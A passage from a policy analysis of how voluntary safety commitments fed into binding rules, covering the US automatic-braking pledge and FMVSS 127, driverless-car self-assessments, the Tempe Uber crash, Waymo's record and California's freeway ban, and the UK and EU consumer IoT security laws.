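These percentages count crashes of all kinds, most of which are not fatal. A system could halve the total by preventing low-speed collisions and still save few lives. The pledge's national effect was also modest at first, because old cars stay on the road for many years. IIHS later raised its estimate to 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries prevented by 2025. That number of crashes is less than 2% of the rear-end crashes in a single year.

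### The 2024 standard

In November 2021, before the pledge's deadline, Congress ordered the Department of Transportation to require automatic braking. NHTSA proposed a rule in June 2023 and issued it in May 2024 as Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127.

| | Pledge, 2016 | FMVSS 127, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Test speeds toward a vehicle ahead | 12 and 24 mph | Up to 50 mph if the driver doesn't brake, 62 mph if the driver does |
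| Result required | Slow by more than 10 mph in one test or 5 mph in both | No contact |
| Pedestrians | Not covered | No contact in the tests |
| Darkness | Not covered | Pedestrian tests in daylight and darkness |
| Vehicles covered | 95% of each company's output | All new light vehicles |
| Deadline | September 2022 (heavier vehicles 2025) | September 2029 (small makers 2030) |
| Expected lives saved | About 40 a year | At least 362 a year |
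| If a vehicle falls short | No penalty | Recall |

The consumer groups took the figure of 40 lives from a 2014 NHTSA estimate for crash imminent braking and applied it to the pledge. NHTSA calculated the two figures differently, and the higher one includes pedestrians, so the ratio between them is only a rough guide.

NHTSA was now much more critical of voluntary measures than it had been in 2017. It credited the pledge with putting automatic braking on about 90% of new vehicles made in 2022, but only about 65% could pass the tougher rear-end tests in NHTSA's ratings program. Most deaths and injuries happened at speeds above those in the pledge. NHTSA also noted that electronic stability control and rear-view cameras had earlier reached only about 70% of vehicles while it relied on ratings to promote them.

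The agency could demand more in 2024 partly because so many cars already had the sensors. It estimated that most vehicles would need only better software and that 5% would need a second radar, at a total cost of $354 million a year. This is less than $700,000 for each life saved or equivalent number of injuries prevented, and the department considers $11.6 million worth spending.

### The lawsuit and the proposed delay

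Carmakers asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule in June 2024. In November the agency granted small parts of their petitions but kept the main requirements and the 2029 deadline. John Bozzella, head of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the industry's main trade group, called this "a disastrous decision" that would make cars more expensive and frustrate drivers (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*).

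On January 17, 2025, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation asked a federal appeals court to review the rule. Its announcement, *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation’s Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), presented the voluntary commitment as background. Three days later the new Trump administration froze pending regulations. In February the court agreed to put the case on hold while the government reviewed the rule. The case was still on hold in April 2026, according to Harris and colleagues, and the judges had not decided whether the rule was lawful.

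On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031, or 2032 for small manufacturers. In its preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. NHTSA's administrator said in the agency's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that "the technology has not progressed as much as expected." The agency is also asking for evidence on whether the requirements are practicable and how often cars brake without good reason, which could itself cause crashes.

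Despite that title, the change is only a proposal. The public has 60 days to comment, and the deadline remains 2029 until NHTSA issues a final rule. Safety groups oppose the delay. In Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), the group's president found it remarkable that such a large industry could not meet the requirements in three more years. If NHTSA's estimate of 362 lives is right, two more years of selling cars that don't meet the standard would lead to roughly 700 more deaths over those cars' lifetimes. The real number would be lower, since many cars will meet some or all of the requirements early.

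### Head start or postponement

The consumer groups were wrong to predict a freeze. Carmakers went well beyond the pledge, and the systems became more effective. The legal standard that followed was far stricter and did not copy the 12 mph test, so this is not a case of lock-in. Cars still perform worst at high speed and in the dark, where the pledge required nothing, but those are also the hardest conditions for the sensors.

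The groups have a better case that the pledge postponed a rule. If NHTSA had granted their petition and kept to its own forecast, a standard would have taken effect in 2025, four years before the current deadline and six before the proposed one. But NHTSA rarely keeps to such forecasts. Congress ordered it to write 22 rules between 2012 and 2015, and by 2022 it had finished six, all late, according to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026). NHTSA was also slow to regulate heavy trucks, which the pledge didn't cover. It agreed in October 2015 to write a braking rule for them and did not propose one until 2023.

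An earlier rule would probably also have been weaker. The petition asked for the tests that NHTSA was using or planning for its ratings and research, and its three braking functions dealt with rear-end crashes rather than pedestrians. About 65% of new vehicles could already pass the ratings tests by 2022, so a rule based on them would mainly have improved the rest. That would have been a real gain, particularly for buyers of cheaper models. But it might also have left the United States with a modest standard that NHTSA had little time or staff to strengthen, as happened with OSHA's chemical limits.

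On balance, the pledge seems to have been worthwhile. It sped up the adoption of a technology that prevents about half of rear-end crashes, and the sensors carmakers installed made the later rule cheap to meet. The harm came from NHTSA's decision to treat the pledge as a substitute for regulation. Each company's letter expressly left the agency free to pursue stronger braking, and by November 2019 NHTSA had published a draft test procedure for pedestrian systems. It could have begun a rulemaking then, while the slower carmakers were still working toward 95%, but it didn't propose a rule until almost two years after Congress ordered one.

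## Driverless cars: from optional safety reports to compulsory crash data

The voluntary documents on driverless cars from the same period as the braking pledge define terms, list topics for developers to consider and explain how to argue that a car is safe. They set no level of safety that a car must reach and, unlike the pledge, contain no performance figures.

### Levels, safety cases and self-assessments

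SAE International, an engineering society, first published its standard J3016 in 2014. It defines six levels of automation according to how the car and the human divide the driving.

| Level | What the car does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or intervenes briefly | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road constantly |
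| 3 | Drives itself in set conditions | Takes over when the car asks |
| 4 | Drives itself in set conditions and can stop safely without help | Nothing, within those conditions |
| 5 | Drives itself anywhere a person could | Nothing |

A car's automation level doesn't measure how well it drives, so a car that crashes often can still be Level 4.

Governments use the levels to decide which cars need permission. California's 2018 regulations cover Levels 3 to 5 and incorporate the September 2016 edition of J3016 by reference. Developers may therefore have a reason to claim a lower level of automation. In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco without a test permit, arguing that the state's law didn't apply to cars that a person had to monitor. California revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber moved them to Arizona, where the rules were much looser.

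The testing organization UL published UL 4600 in 2020 for cars that need no human supervision. A developer following it writes a safety case, a structured argument that links each claim about safety to evidence. For example, a developer might claim that its car avoids pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks. The developer would divide this into narrower claims about detecting people, predicting their paths and braking in time, then support each one with test results. An assessor can check the safety case for missing hazards and weak evidence. But UL 4600 sets no minimum for the car's performance, so two developers could both follow it and have very different crash rates.

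In September 2016 NHTSA asked driverless-car developers for a letter covering 15 safety topics and said it might later make the letters compulsory. A year later, under a new administration, it cut the list to 12 by dropping registration and certification, privacy, and ethics. It also renamed the letters "voluntary safety self-assessments" and stressed that nobody had to submit one.

The best account of what followed is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents but can't make rules. It counts 16 developers that had submitted a self-assessment, while 62 had permits to test in California. The comparison is rough, since some of the 16 may not have tested there, but it suggests that most developers submitted nothing. The assessments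 that were submitted varied widely in detail and in the topics they covered.

The NTSB blamed the vague guidance as well as the lack of a legal duty. For instance, developers were only "encouraged to consider whether it is reasonable and appropriate" to monitor a human driver's attention. NHTSA also published no evaluation of the reports, so developers had little to gain from writing a frank report.

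### The crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo to which Uber had added its own automated driving system. A paid operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if something went wrong.

The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was traveling at about 45 mph. Hard braking could have stopped it in just over two seconds. But the software didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and when the classification changed, it didn't use her earlier positions to predict her path.

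With 1.2 seconds left, the system determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to brake in an emergency only if braking would prevent the crash entirely, and by then it could not. The operator had to respond, but she was looking down at her phone, on which she had been streaming a television show, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and estimated that an attentive person would have had two to four seconds to react. It also found that Uber had removed several safeguards:

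- Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking to avoid possible radar interference. When a British research group restaged the crash with a standard Volvo of the same model, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially.
- About five months earlier, it had gone from two operators per car to one.
- It had cameras pointed at its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

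Uber's self-driving division had no safety plan, safety department or dedicated safety manager. It banned phone use but did little to enforce the ban. None of this broke a federal safety standard. Automatic braking wasn't compulsory, so Uber could legally switch it off.

The technology for the missing safeguards existed at the time. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it left Volvo's braking system on, put two people in each car and installed cameras that alerted supervisors when an operator looked away. In March 2015, three years before Herzberg died, SAE had published guidelines on training and overseeing test operators, but no law required Uber to follow them.

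### What the investigators asked for

The NTSB asked NHTSA to make self-assessments compulsory for anyone testing automated cars on public roads. It also asked NHTSA to evaluate each assessment and decide whether the company's safeguards, including its monitoring of operators, were adequate.

Evaluating safety reports matters more than requiring companies to submit them. A compulsory report that nobody checked might have changed little at Uber, which already had sensible written policies but didn't enforce them. Responsible Care's self-assessments had a similar weakness. An evaluator could have asked Uber who reviewed the camera footage and how often.

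NTSB acknowledged that a standard test for how well a car perceives its surroundings would be hard to write. But it considered a framework for safe testing "attainable", because NHTSA's 12 topics already provided the outline. The self-assessments remained voluntary after NHTSA replied in March 2020.

States responded differently to the crash. Pennsylvania officials told NTSB that it had significantly influenced the testing guidance they published that July. Arizona still had no safety-focused approval process when NTSB finished its report 20 months after the crash. NTSB asked Arizona to require applications for testing and have experts review them.

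### The crash-reporting order

In June 2021, NHTSA introduced its first broad reporting duty for automated cars, a Standing General Order that requires manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 driver assistance. NHTSA issued the order under its power to demand information (*First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, 2021), so it didn't first have to decide how safe an automated car should be.

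A misleading crash report can lead to a penalty, unlike a self-assessment. In October 2023 a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors company, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had just struck. The robotaxi then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and the company agreed in 2024 to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

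NHTSA loosened the order in April 2025, effective June 16. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. They no longer have to report minor driverless crashes with less than $1,000 of property damage, or Level 2 crashes that would have been reportable only because a vehicle needed towing. NHTSA's chief counsel said the changes would let developers "spend less time on unnecessary process while still advancing safety", according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025).

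There is a reasonable case for dropping trivial crashes, since a robotaxi company may have to report a scraped bumper that an ordinary driver would never mention. But the change means that figures from before and after June 2025 aren't directly comparable, so a drop in reported crashes that summer might not mean the cars became safer.

The data are most useful for finding patterns, such as one company's cars repeatedly hitting the same kind of object. They are much less useful for ranking companies, because the order doesn't require companies to report the total distance their fleets drive. If one company reports 100 crashes over 50 million miles and another reports 20 over 2 million, the second company's crash rate is five times as high. NHTSA also warns that several companies may report the same crash and give different details. For Level 2 cars, a manufacturer whose vehicles automatically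 transmit crash data will learn of more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints.

The order also doesn't cover dangerous driving unless it causes a crash. This gap became important for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company and the largest operator of paid driverless rides in the United States.

### Waymo's safety record

Waymo combines its crash reports with its own mileage figures and compares the result with an estimate for human drivers. Its latest analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

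The human crash rate is the less reliable figure in this comparison, because the police never hear about many minor crashes and researchers have to estimate how many are missing. But even if the true human rate were a third lower than Waymo's benchmark, its cars would still have about 73% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

Outside checks are scarce. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a 2024 study of liability claims, which don't depend on police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than human drivers. Swiss Re supplied the insurance data for the human benchmark, but Waymo employees were among the authors, so the study was only partly independent.

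There is much less evidence on deaths. US roads see roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven, or about three over 270 million miles. A fleet as safe as the average driver could easily have one death or six over that distance. It would take far more driving to establish whether Waymo prevents deaths as much as it prevents injuries.

A very low overall crash rate can also hide specific faults. In 2026 Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway trips after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Its cars had also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. A human driver who behaved this way could lose their license.

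### California's permits and the freeway bar

California began regulating automated test cars in 2014 and added rules for cars with no one at the wheel in 2018. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with an operator, testing without one and offering a service to the public, and can suspend them.

Test operators need special training. Companies must first test their cars in controlled conditions, and they must report crashes and how often the automated system disengages. To test without an operator, they must also monitor the cars remotely and do more extensive trials beforehand. By January 2019 the state had approved 62 permits for testing with an operator, one for testing without, and none for public service.

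On November 11, 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three of the company's cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. The DMV said Waymo's cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective action. Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incidents involved no collisions or injuries.

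If Waymo is right, the federal crash-reporting order wouldn't have captured what happened on Highway 101. California could act without waiting for someone to get hurt because Waymo needed the state's permission to operate. *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the restriction applies to both public service and driverless testing. It will remain until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo's cars may still use other roads.

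The order led Waymo to pause freeway rides in every market where it offered them, not just California, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. This was Waymo's second freeway halt in California that year.

### Federal proposals and bills

Congress came close to giving the self-assessments legal force. In September 2017 the House passed a bill that would have required developers to certify the safety of their automated systems to NHTSA, but it and a companion bill stalled in the Senate. The House bill would also have overridden state rules on how automated cars perform.

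The same trade-off has returned with the SELF DRIVE Act, which Representative Bob Latta introduced in February 2026. The bill would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and aim to replace state-by-state rules with a federal framework, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). If such a law removed California's permit powers before NHTSA had its own standard, it could leave the public less protected than it is now.

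NHTSA is planning such a standard. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg in July 2026 that the agency would identify "behavioral competencies" for automated cars and develop tests to measure them. He hopes to finish before the current presidential term ends in January 2029. The agency planned to begin by asking for public comment, so a binding requirement is still some way off.

NHTSA has moved faster to remove rules written for human drivers. In June 2026 it proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in cars that no human will drive, which would help Tesla introduce its Cybercab. Morrison said the agency would keep its performance requirements and remove only those that restrict design. Dropping the requirement is sensible for a part nobody will use, but it doesn't address how the car behaves in a construction zone.

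### The British and United Nations rules

Britain chose to set the legal test before allowing driverless cars into general use. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers must write safety principles aimed at making authorized vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A company must take legal responsibility for how each authorized vehicle drives. Hiding safety information from the regulator can be a crime, with heavier penalties if someone is killed or seriously injured.

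The Act's test is whether a vehicle can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. It doesn't use SAE's levels, which makes it harder for a company to escape regulation by choosing a convenient label. But the safety target is still general, and much depends on the detailed principles and on how regulators apply them. The government has aimed to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

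The United Nations adopted its own rules in two forms on June 24, 2026, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. UN Regulation 185 binds the countries that apply it, which are expected to include the EU's members, Japan and South Korea, and those countries recognize each other's approvals. The parallel Global Technical Regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China, and each country decides whether to put it into law.

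Under both texts, a manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It must have a safety management system covering the car's whole life, submit to audits and present a safety case. Once the cars are on the road, it must monitor them and report significant safety events. The rules make much of what UL 4600 recommends legally binding and give a regulator the power to refuse approval.

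Even so, they contain few numerical requirements. The template requires, for example, that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision", but Sidley notes that it sets no quantitative performance thresholds. Japan's representative told the UN forum that the rules rely more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring than on pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle regulations. Much will therefore depend on the skill of the officials who review each case.

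American law makes this approach difficult to copy. US manufacturers certify their own cars, and federal standards must be specific and objective. Morrison wants a manufacturer to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle meets the requirements, but a safety case requires someone to judge whether an argument is good enough. Sidley's lawyers think the United States will almost certainly not adopt the UN text, though the text might influence regulators and companies.

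A company can tune its software to pass a fixed set of tests, and the software can still fail in a situation the tests leave out. A company with good writers might also produce a persuasive safety case for a weak product. A regulator could reasonably require both, with tests for common hazards and a safety case for the rest.

### Did the voluntary documents hold the law down?

| Binding rules | Link to the voluntary documents | What they add |
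|---|---|---|
| US crash-reporting order, 2021 | SAE's categories determine which cars it covers | A duty to report crashes, but no required level of safety |
| California permits, 2018 rules | Levels 3 to 5 from a dated edition of J3016 | State permission, which the DMV can restrict |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act, 2024 | Its own definition of self-driving | A safety target based on human drivers, and criminal penalties |
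| UN Regulation 185, 2026 | Terms that J3016 also defines, and a safety case like UL 4600's | Approval, audits and reporting once cars are on the road |

None of the later rules copied a weak safety requirement from the voluntary documents, because those documents had no numerical requirement to copy. The opposite happened with OSHA's chemical limits. The voluntary documents mainly supplied concepts. For instance, the UN rules use J3016's term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a system is meant to work. SAE International also helped provide the secretariat for the UN drafting group, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

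UL 4600's influence is harder to establish, because the UN might well have chosen safety cases without it. Safety cases were already common in industries such as offshore oil and nuclear power, and the UN group began its work in 2019, before UL published the standard.

The self-assessments have a worse record. They gave NHTSA a federal policy on automated driving without requiring companies to do anything, and ten years after the first guidance there is still no federal standard for how an automated car must drive. But there is less evidence that they forestalled regulation than there is for the braking pledge, which NHTSA explicitly cited when it refused to write a rule. The technology was immature, and regulators might have written a poor driving test in 2017. The lack of rules for companies testing these cars is harder to excuse, since keeping a human operator attentive didn't depend on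 solving automated driving.

J3016 may still cause a subtler kind of lock-in. Both California's permits and the UN rules start at Level 3, so they don't cover a Level 2 system even if it steers, brakes and changes lanes for most of a journey. SAE drew that line to describe who is supposed to watch the road, but people watch less carefully as the system improves, as the Tempe crash showed, and a car that needs a human supervisor can be more dangerous than one that doesn't.

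## Internet-connected consumer products: from a 13-point code to binding law

Unlike the voluntary documents on driverless cars, the UK's 2018 code of practice for internet-connected products contained requirements that a law could copy. The law that followed requires less, making one of the code's 13 guidelines compulsory more or less in full and two in part.

### Default passwords and the Mirai attacks

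Many cheap cameras, routers and baby monitors used to ship with the same username and password, such as "admin, admin". Manufacturers expected buyers to change them. Some listed the passwords on their websites for convenience and left customers to find and install security updates themselves, according to Taylor Wessing's *The threat of convenient connectivity*.

In 2016 criminals exploited this with malware called Mirai. It searched the internet for connected devices, tried a short list of factory passwords on each and took over any device where one worked. Its operators could then flood a target with traffic from the captured devices until it could no longer respond to real users. That October, such an attack on Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, made Twitter, Netflix and other large sites unreachable for many Americans for hours.

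The owner of a hijacked camera might not notice, because the camera still worked. Neither the owner nor the manufacturer paid for the damage to Dyn's customers, so neither had much reason to spend money on security. The UK government's *PSTI (Product Security) regime*, a set of slides on the later law, lists this among the reasons for a compulsory minimum.

Security researchers often find such flaws before criminals do. A vulnerability disclosure policy tells researchers whom to contact and what will happen next. In 2018, more than 90% of 331 manufacturers supplying the UK had no adequate disclosure program, according to the *Government response to the Regulatory proposals for consumer Internet of Things* (2020) from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), which led the government's work on the problem.

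### How a government code became a standard

DCMS began a review in December 2016 with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on computer security. They consulted more than 100 companies, academics, retailers, consumer groups and foreign governments. David Rogers, who runs the security firm Copper Horse, drafted the code with the department. His blog post *A Code of Practice for Security in Consumer IoT Products and Services* also credits the NCSC and the privacy regulator with feedback. (IoT, short for "internet of things", is the usual name for connected devices.) Lipner writes in *UK Releases Code of Practice for Consumer IoT Security* that SAFECode, an industry group for secure software, contributed its own guidance.

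The UK government published the final version of its *Code of Practice for consumer IoT security* in October 2018. Companies helped write it, but the government decided what went in, whereas the carmakers' braking pledge could contain only what 20 companies would sign. The UK code is therefore weak evidence on whether industries write lenient standards, but better evidence on what happens when legislators take up a fairly demanding voluntary text.

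Some of the code's guidelines are precise. Every device password must be unique, for instance, and a factory reset must not restore a universal one. Others leave much more to the manufacturer, who should, for example, encrypt sensitive data in a way "appropriate to the properties of the technology and usage". The government argued that detailed advice on encryption would soon go out of date. The code had no compliance test and no deadline.

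ETSI, one of Europe's standards bodies, turned the code into a technical specification in February 2019 and a full European standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020. British officials contributed heavily to the standard. It splits the guidelines into numbered provisions, so a law can cite one without adopting the rest. The UK's *Government response to the call for views* (2021) argued that the time had come for enforcement because internationally accepted standards now existed. This supports the favorable view of early standards, since ministers found it easier to propose a law once companies in many countries recognized the standard it was based on.

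The code did little to forestall that law. DCMS opened its first consultation on regulation in May 2019, seven months after publishing the final code. In July 2020 the UK government said that many organizations had adopted the guidelines but that poor security was still common and change had "not been swift enough". Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in December 2022, and its product security rules took effect on April 29, 2024. Companies could ignore the code for five and a half years without breaking any law based on it, but there is no sign that ministers relied on the code instead of legislating.

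### Three guidelines out of 13

The Act lets ministers set security requirements, which are set out in the UK government's *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products) Regulations* (2023).

| Guideline in the 2018 code | Duty under the UK product security law |
|---|---|
| 1. No default passwords | Yes: each password must be unique to the product or chosen by the user, and not easy to guess |
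| 2. Vulnerability disclosure policy | In part: publish a contact and say when people who report a flaw will hear back |
| 3. Keep software updated | In part: publish the minimum period for security updates |
| 4. Store passwords and keys securely | No |
| 5. Communicate securely | No |
| 6. Minimize exposure to attack | No |
| 7. Check that software is genuine | No |
| 8. Protect personal data | No, but data protection law already applied |
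| 9. Cope with outages | No |
| 10. Monitor data for signs of attack | No |
| 11. Make personal data easy to delete | No |
| 12. Make setup and maintenance easy | No |
| 13. Validate input data | No |

The second and third duties are much narrower than the guidelines behind them. Under the code, companies should act on reported flaws in a timely manner, usually within about 90 days. The law only requires them to publish a contact and a timetable for replies. The code also called for timely updates over a period appropriate to the device. Under the law, a company may choose any period, even six months for a doorbell camera, as long as it publishes the end date and doesn't later shorten the period.

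The main reason for starting with these three came from the NCSC, which thought they would make the "most fundamental difference", were proportionate to the threat and applied to every kind of device. It argued that the other ten guidelines "would make minimal difference" if researchers couldn't report flaws and owners didn't know whether their devices still received updates. DCMS added that a staged approach would give manufacturers time to adapt, and that some guidelines don't suit every product.

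The NCSC was probably right about the order. New flaws can appear in almost any software, and a company can't fix a flaw it never hears about. But this argument supports a duty to fix flaws at least as strongly as a duty to publish a contact for reporting them. Some of the other guidelines also help without any reports from researchers. Encryption, for example, can stop a stranger on the same network from watching a baby monitor.

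DCMS had also consulted on a stricter option, under which retailers could sell only products labelled as meeting all 13 guidelines. Many respondents accepted the top three as a minimum, but several wanted more. One warned of "a race to the bottom" in which companies would meet those three and ignore the rest. In its *Response to the consultation on the Government's regulatory proposals*, the Open Rights Group accepted the three as a baseline but feared they would become a ceiling. DCMS replied that it intended to add requirements later.

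Ministers can add requirements through regulations, without a new Act. In 2021 the government listed areas where it might do so, including encryption, secure design and software updates. Ministers have since amended the regulations to exempt cars and to accept security labels from Japan and Singapore, but there are still only three requirements. Desktop computers, laptops and tablets without a cellular connection also remain exempt. In the government's 2020 consultation, 62% of those who answered the question wanted laptops included. Officials left them out for the time being because sellers often reconfigure them for each customer, which makes it harder to say who is responsible for the finished product.

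The regulations also still cite the June 2020 edition of EN 303 645, although ETSI has published a newer one. The outdated citation matters less here than it did for OSHA's chemical limits. The three requirements are written into the law itself, and the standard is only an optional way to show compliance, so an old citation can't keep the legal minimum low.

### Eight years of disclosure surveys

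The evidence on one of the three guidelines is unusually good. Copper Horse has checked every year since 2018 how many manufacturers of connected products have a public way to report a vulnerability, and the IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, publishes the results. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest figures.

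| Year | Manufacturers with a way to report flaws | Events that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.7% | UK code |
| 2019 | 13.3% | First ETSI specification; UK consults on a law |
| 2020 | 18.9% | EN 303 645 |
| 2021 | 21.6% | UK government sets out its planned law |
| 2022 | 27.1% | UK Act passed |
| 2023 | 24.0% | Copper Horse greatly expands its list |
| 2024 | 35.6% | UK law takes effect |
| 2025 | 40.5% | Second survey under the law |

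The researchers build their list from the best-selling connected products at large retailers around the world, then search each manufacturer's website for a policy. The 2025 list had 491 companies. The data are public, and anyone can repeat the check.

Progress under the code alone was slow. Three years after it appeared, nearly four-fifths of manufacturers still had no policy, although one costs little to write. The braking pledge worked faster, but it covered 20 large companies that had to report their progress by name. The code was addressed to hundreds of manufacturers, many of them obscure. In 2025 the researchers found a vehicle tracker with no brand name.

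The law's effect is harder to determine. The figure jumped by almost 12 points in 2024, the year the law took effect, and some of the new policies mention the law by name. But the 2023 figure was artificially low because of the new companies on the list. The share rose by an average of 4.4 points a year from 2018 to 2022 and 4.5 from 2022 to 2025, so on that measure the law made no difference to the pace. Panesar and colleagues were also disappointed not to see an acceleration, and projected that the last manufacturers would adopt a policy in about 2040 if the trend continued.

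This comparison probably understates the law's effect, because the list keeps changing. Of the 68 companies added in 2025, only 24% had a policy, compared with about 43% of those already on it. The list is also global, and a company that sells nothing in Britain has no reason to obey British law. A company with millions of customers also counts the same as one with a few hundred.

A separate check of popular products at large retailers comes closer to what people buy. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of products whose manufacturers had a disclosure policy rose from 73% to 86% at British retailers. It reached 100% at Currys, John Lewis and Argos, but only 60% at Amazon's British site. The share also rose from 61% to 77% at retailers in the EU and from 45% to 78% in the United States, where no comparable federal law applied. The samples are small, and the researchers changed how many products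 they took from each shop. If the American increase is real, either something other than the British law contributed to it or the law had effects abroad. The latter is plausible, since a company that puts a policy on its website for British customers has in effect published it everywhere.

A policy on a website doesn't show that anyone reads the reports. Tefal printed a link to its policy in product manuals, but the link no longer worked by 2025. Peloton, the exercise bike company, met the recommended response times for only 11% of the reports it received through one platform. The researchers also found new policies among a company's legal notices, where few security researchers would look. Rogers drafted the code and co-wrote the survey, but the open data make it easy to check the results.

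### Compliance and enforcement since 2024

Many companies were not ready when the law took effect. Shortly beforehand, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had taken over the policy from DCMS, surveyed 33 manufacturers. Its report, *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), found that 58% met the requirement on reporting flaws, 52% on passwords and 27% on update periods. The government acknowledged that it had interviewed relatively few companies. In the week of the deadline, SafeShark tested 124 products and 92 failed, according to Vigilance Security Magazine's *SafeShark exposes alarming non-compliance rates in connected consumer devices*. SafeShark sells compliance testing, so it had an interest in a high failure rate, but both sources suggest that many manufacturers still fell short of the law's requirements despite the code.

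The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), Britain's product regulator, enforces the law. It can fine a company up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, plus £20,000 a day if the breach continues, according to Privacy World's *What is the PSTI?* (2024). In practice, OPSS has mostly given advice. Its *Delivery Report 2025/26* records more than 100 product assessments and checks on more than 200 manufacturers' disclosure policies, and describes the work as "building evidence for future enforcement". None of the formal actions that OPSS published for October 2025 to March 2026 was under the product security law. They include one against a network cable with a false fire rating and two against toys that could choke a child.

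A new regulator may reasonably spend a year or two helping companies understand their duties. But manufacturers who ignored the code for five years are unlikely to respond to advice alone, and many are overseas sellers with no reputation to protect. The British law has large penalties, whereas Responsible Care had no credible ones, but the public record so far gives companies little reason to fear them.

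### The higher European minimum

The European Union took longer to regulate but has required much more. It started with products that contain a radio, such as Wi-Fi or Bluetooth devices. Since August 2025, most of those that connect to the internet have had to avoid harming networks and protect personal data, and those that transfer money have had to guard against fraud. The Commission had planned to apply these rules from 2024 but gave companies another year because the standards weren't ready.

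CEN and CENELEC wrote a new series of harmonized standards for these rules, EN 18031, instead of reusing EN 303 645. The two overlap heavily on passwords, secure storage, encrypted communication and updates. When the Commission cited EN 18031 in January 2025, it withheld the presumption of conformity from products that let users go without a password. It declined to accept this weak point in the standard, much as the FAA declined to accept ASTM's safeguards against tampering.

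The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in October 2024, goes further by covering nearly all hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, including the laptops that Britain exempts. It leaves out medical devices, cars and a few other products that have their own rules. Its first major duty, reporting vulnerabilities that attackers are already using, took effect on September 11, 2026. The remaining duties apply from December 11, 2027, when the Commission also plans to retire the separate security rules for radio equipment.

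| | UK law, 2024 | Cyber Resilience Act, in full from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords | Explicit ban on universal and easily guessed ones | Secure default settings and protection against unauthorized access |
| Flaws found by researchers | Publish a contact and reply times | Have a coordinated disclosure policy and fix flaws without delay |
| Security updates | Publish how long they will last | Provide them free, normally for at least five years |
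| Encryption, exposure to attack, deleting data | No duty | Required where relevant to the product's risks |
| Flaws under active attack | No duty to tell authorities | Report within 24 hours |
| Outside assessment | None | Required for some higher-risk products |

The Cyber Resilience Act makes most of the 2018 code's subjects compulsory in some form. It also adds duties not in the code, such as keeping a list of a product's software components and alerting the authorities to flaws that attackers are exploiting. EU legislators could consult the British code, EN 303 645 and the British law, and none of these kept the EU's requirements low. A choice by British officials explains the British law's three-item minimum better than any weakness in the voluntary code does.

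Other countries have followed the British choice, however. Australia's rules for smart devices, which cover products made on or after March 4, 2026, match the UK's requirements, according to Panesar and colleagues. A short list is easy for another country to copy and for a manufacturer to meet in several countries at once, which may also make it harder for any one country to add a fourth requirement.

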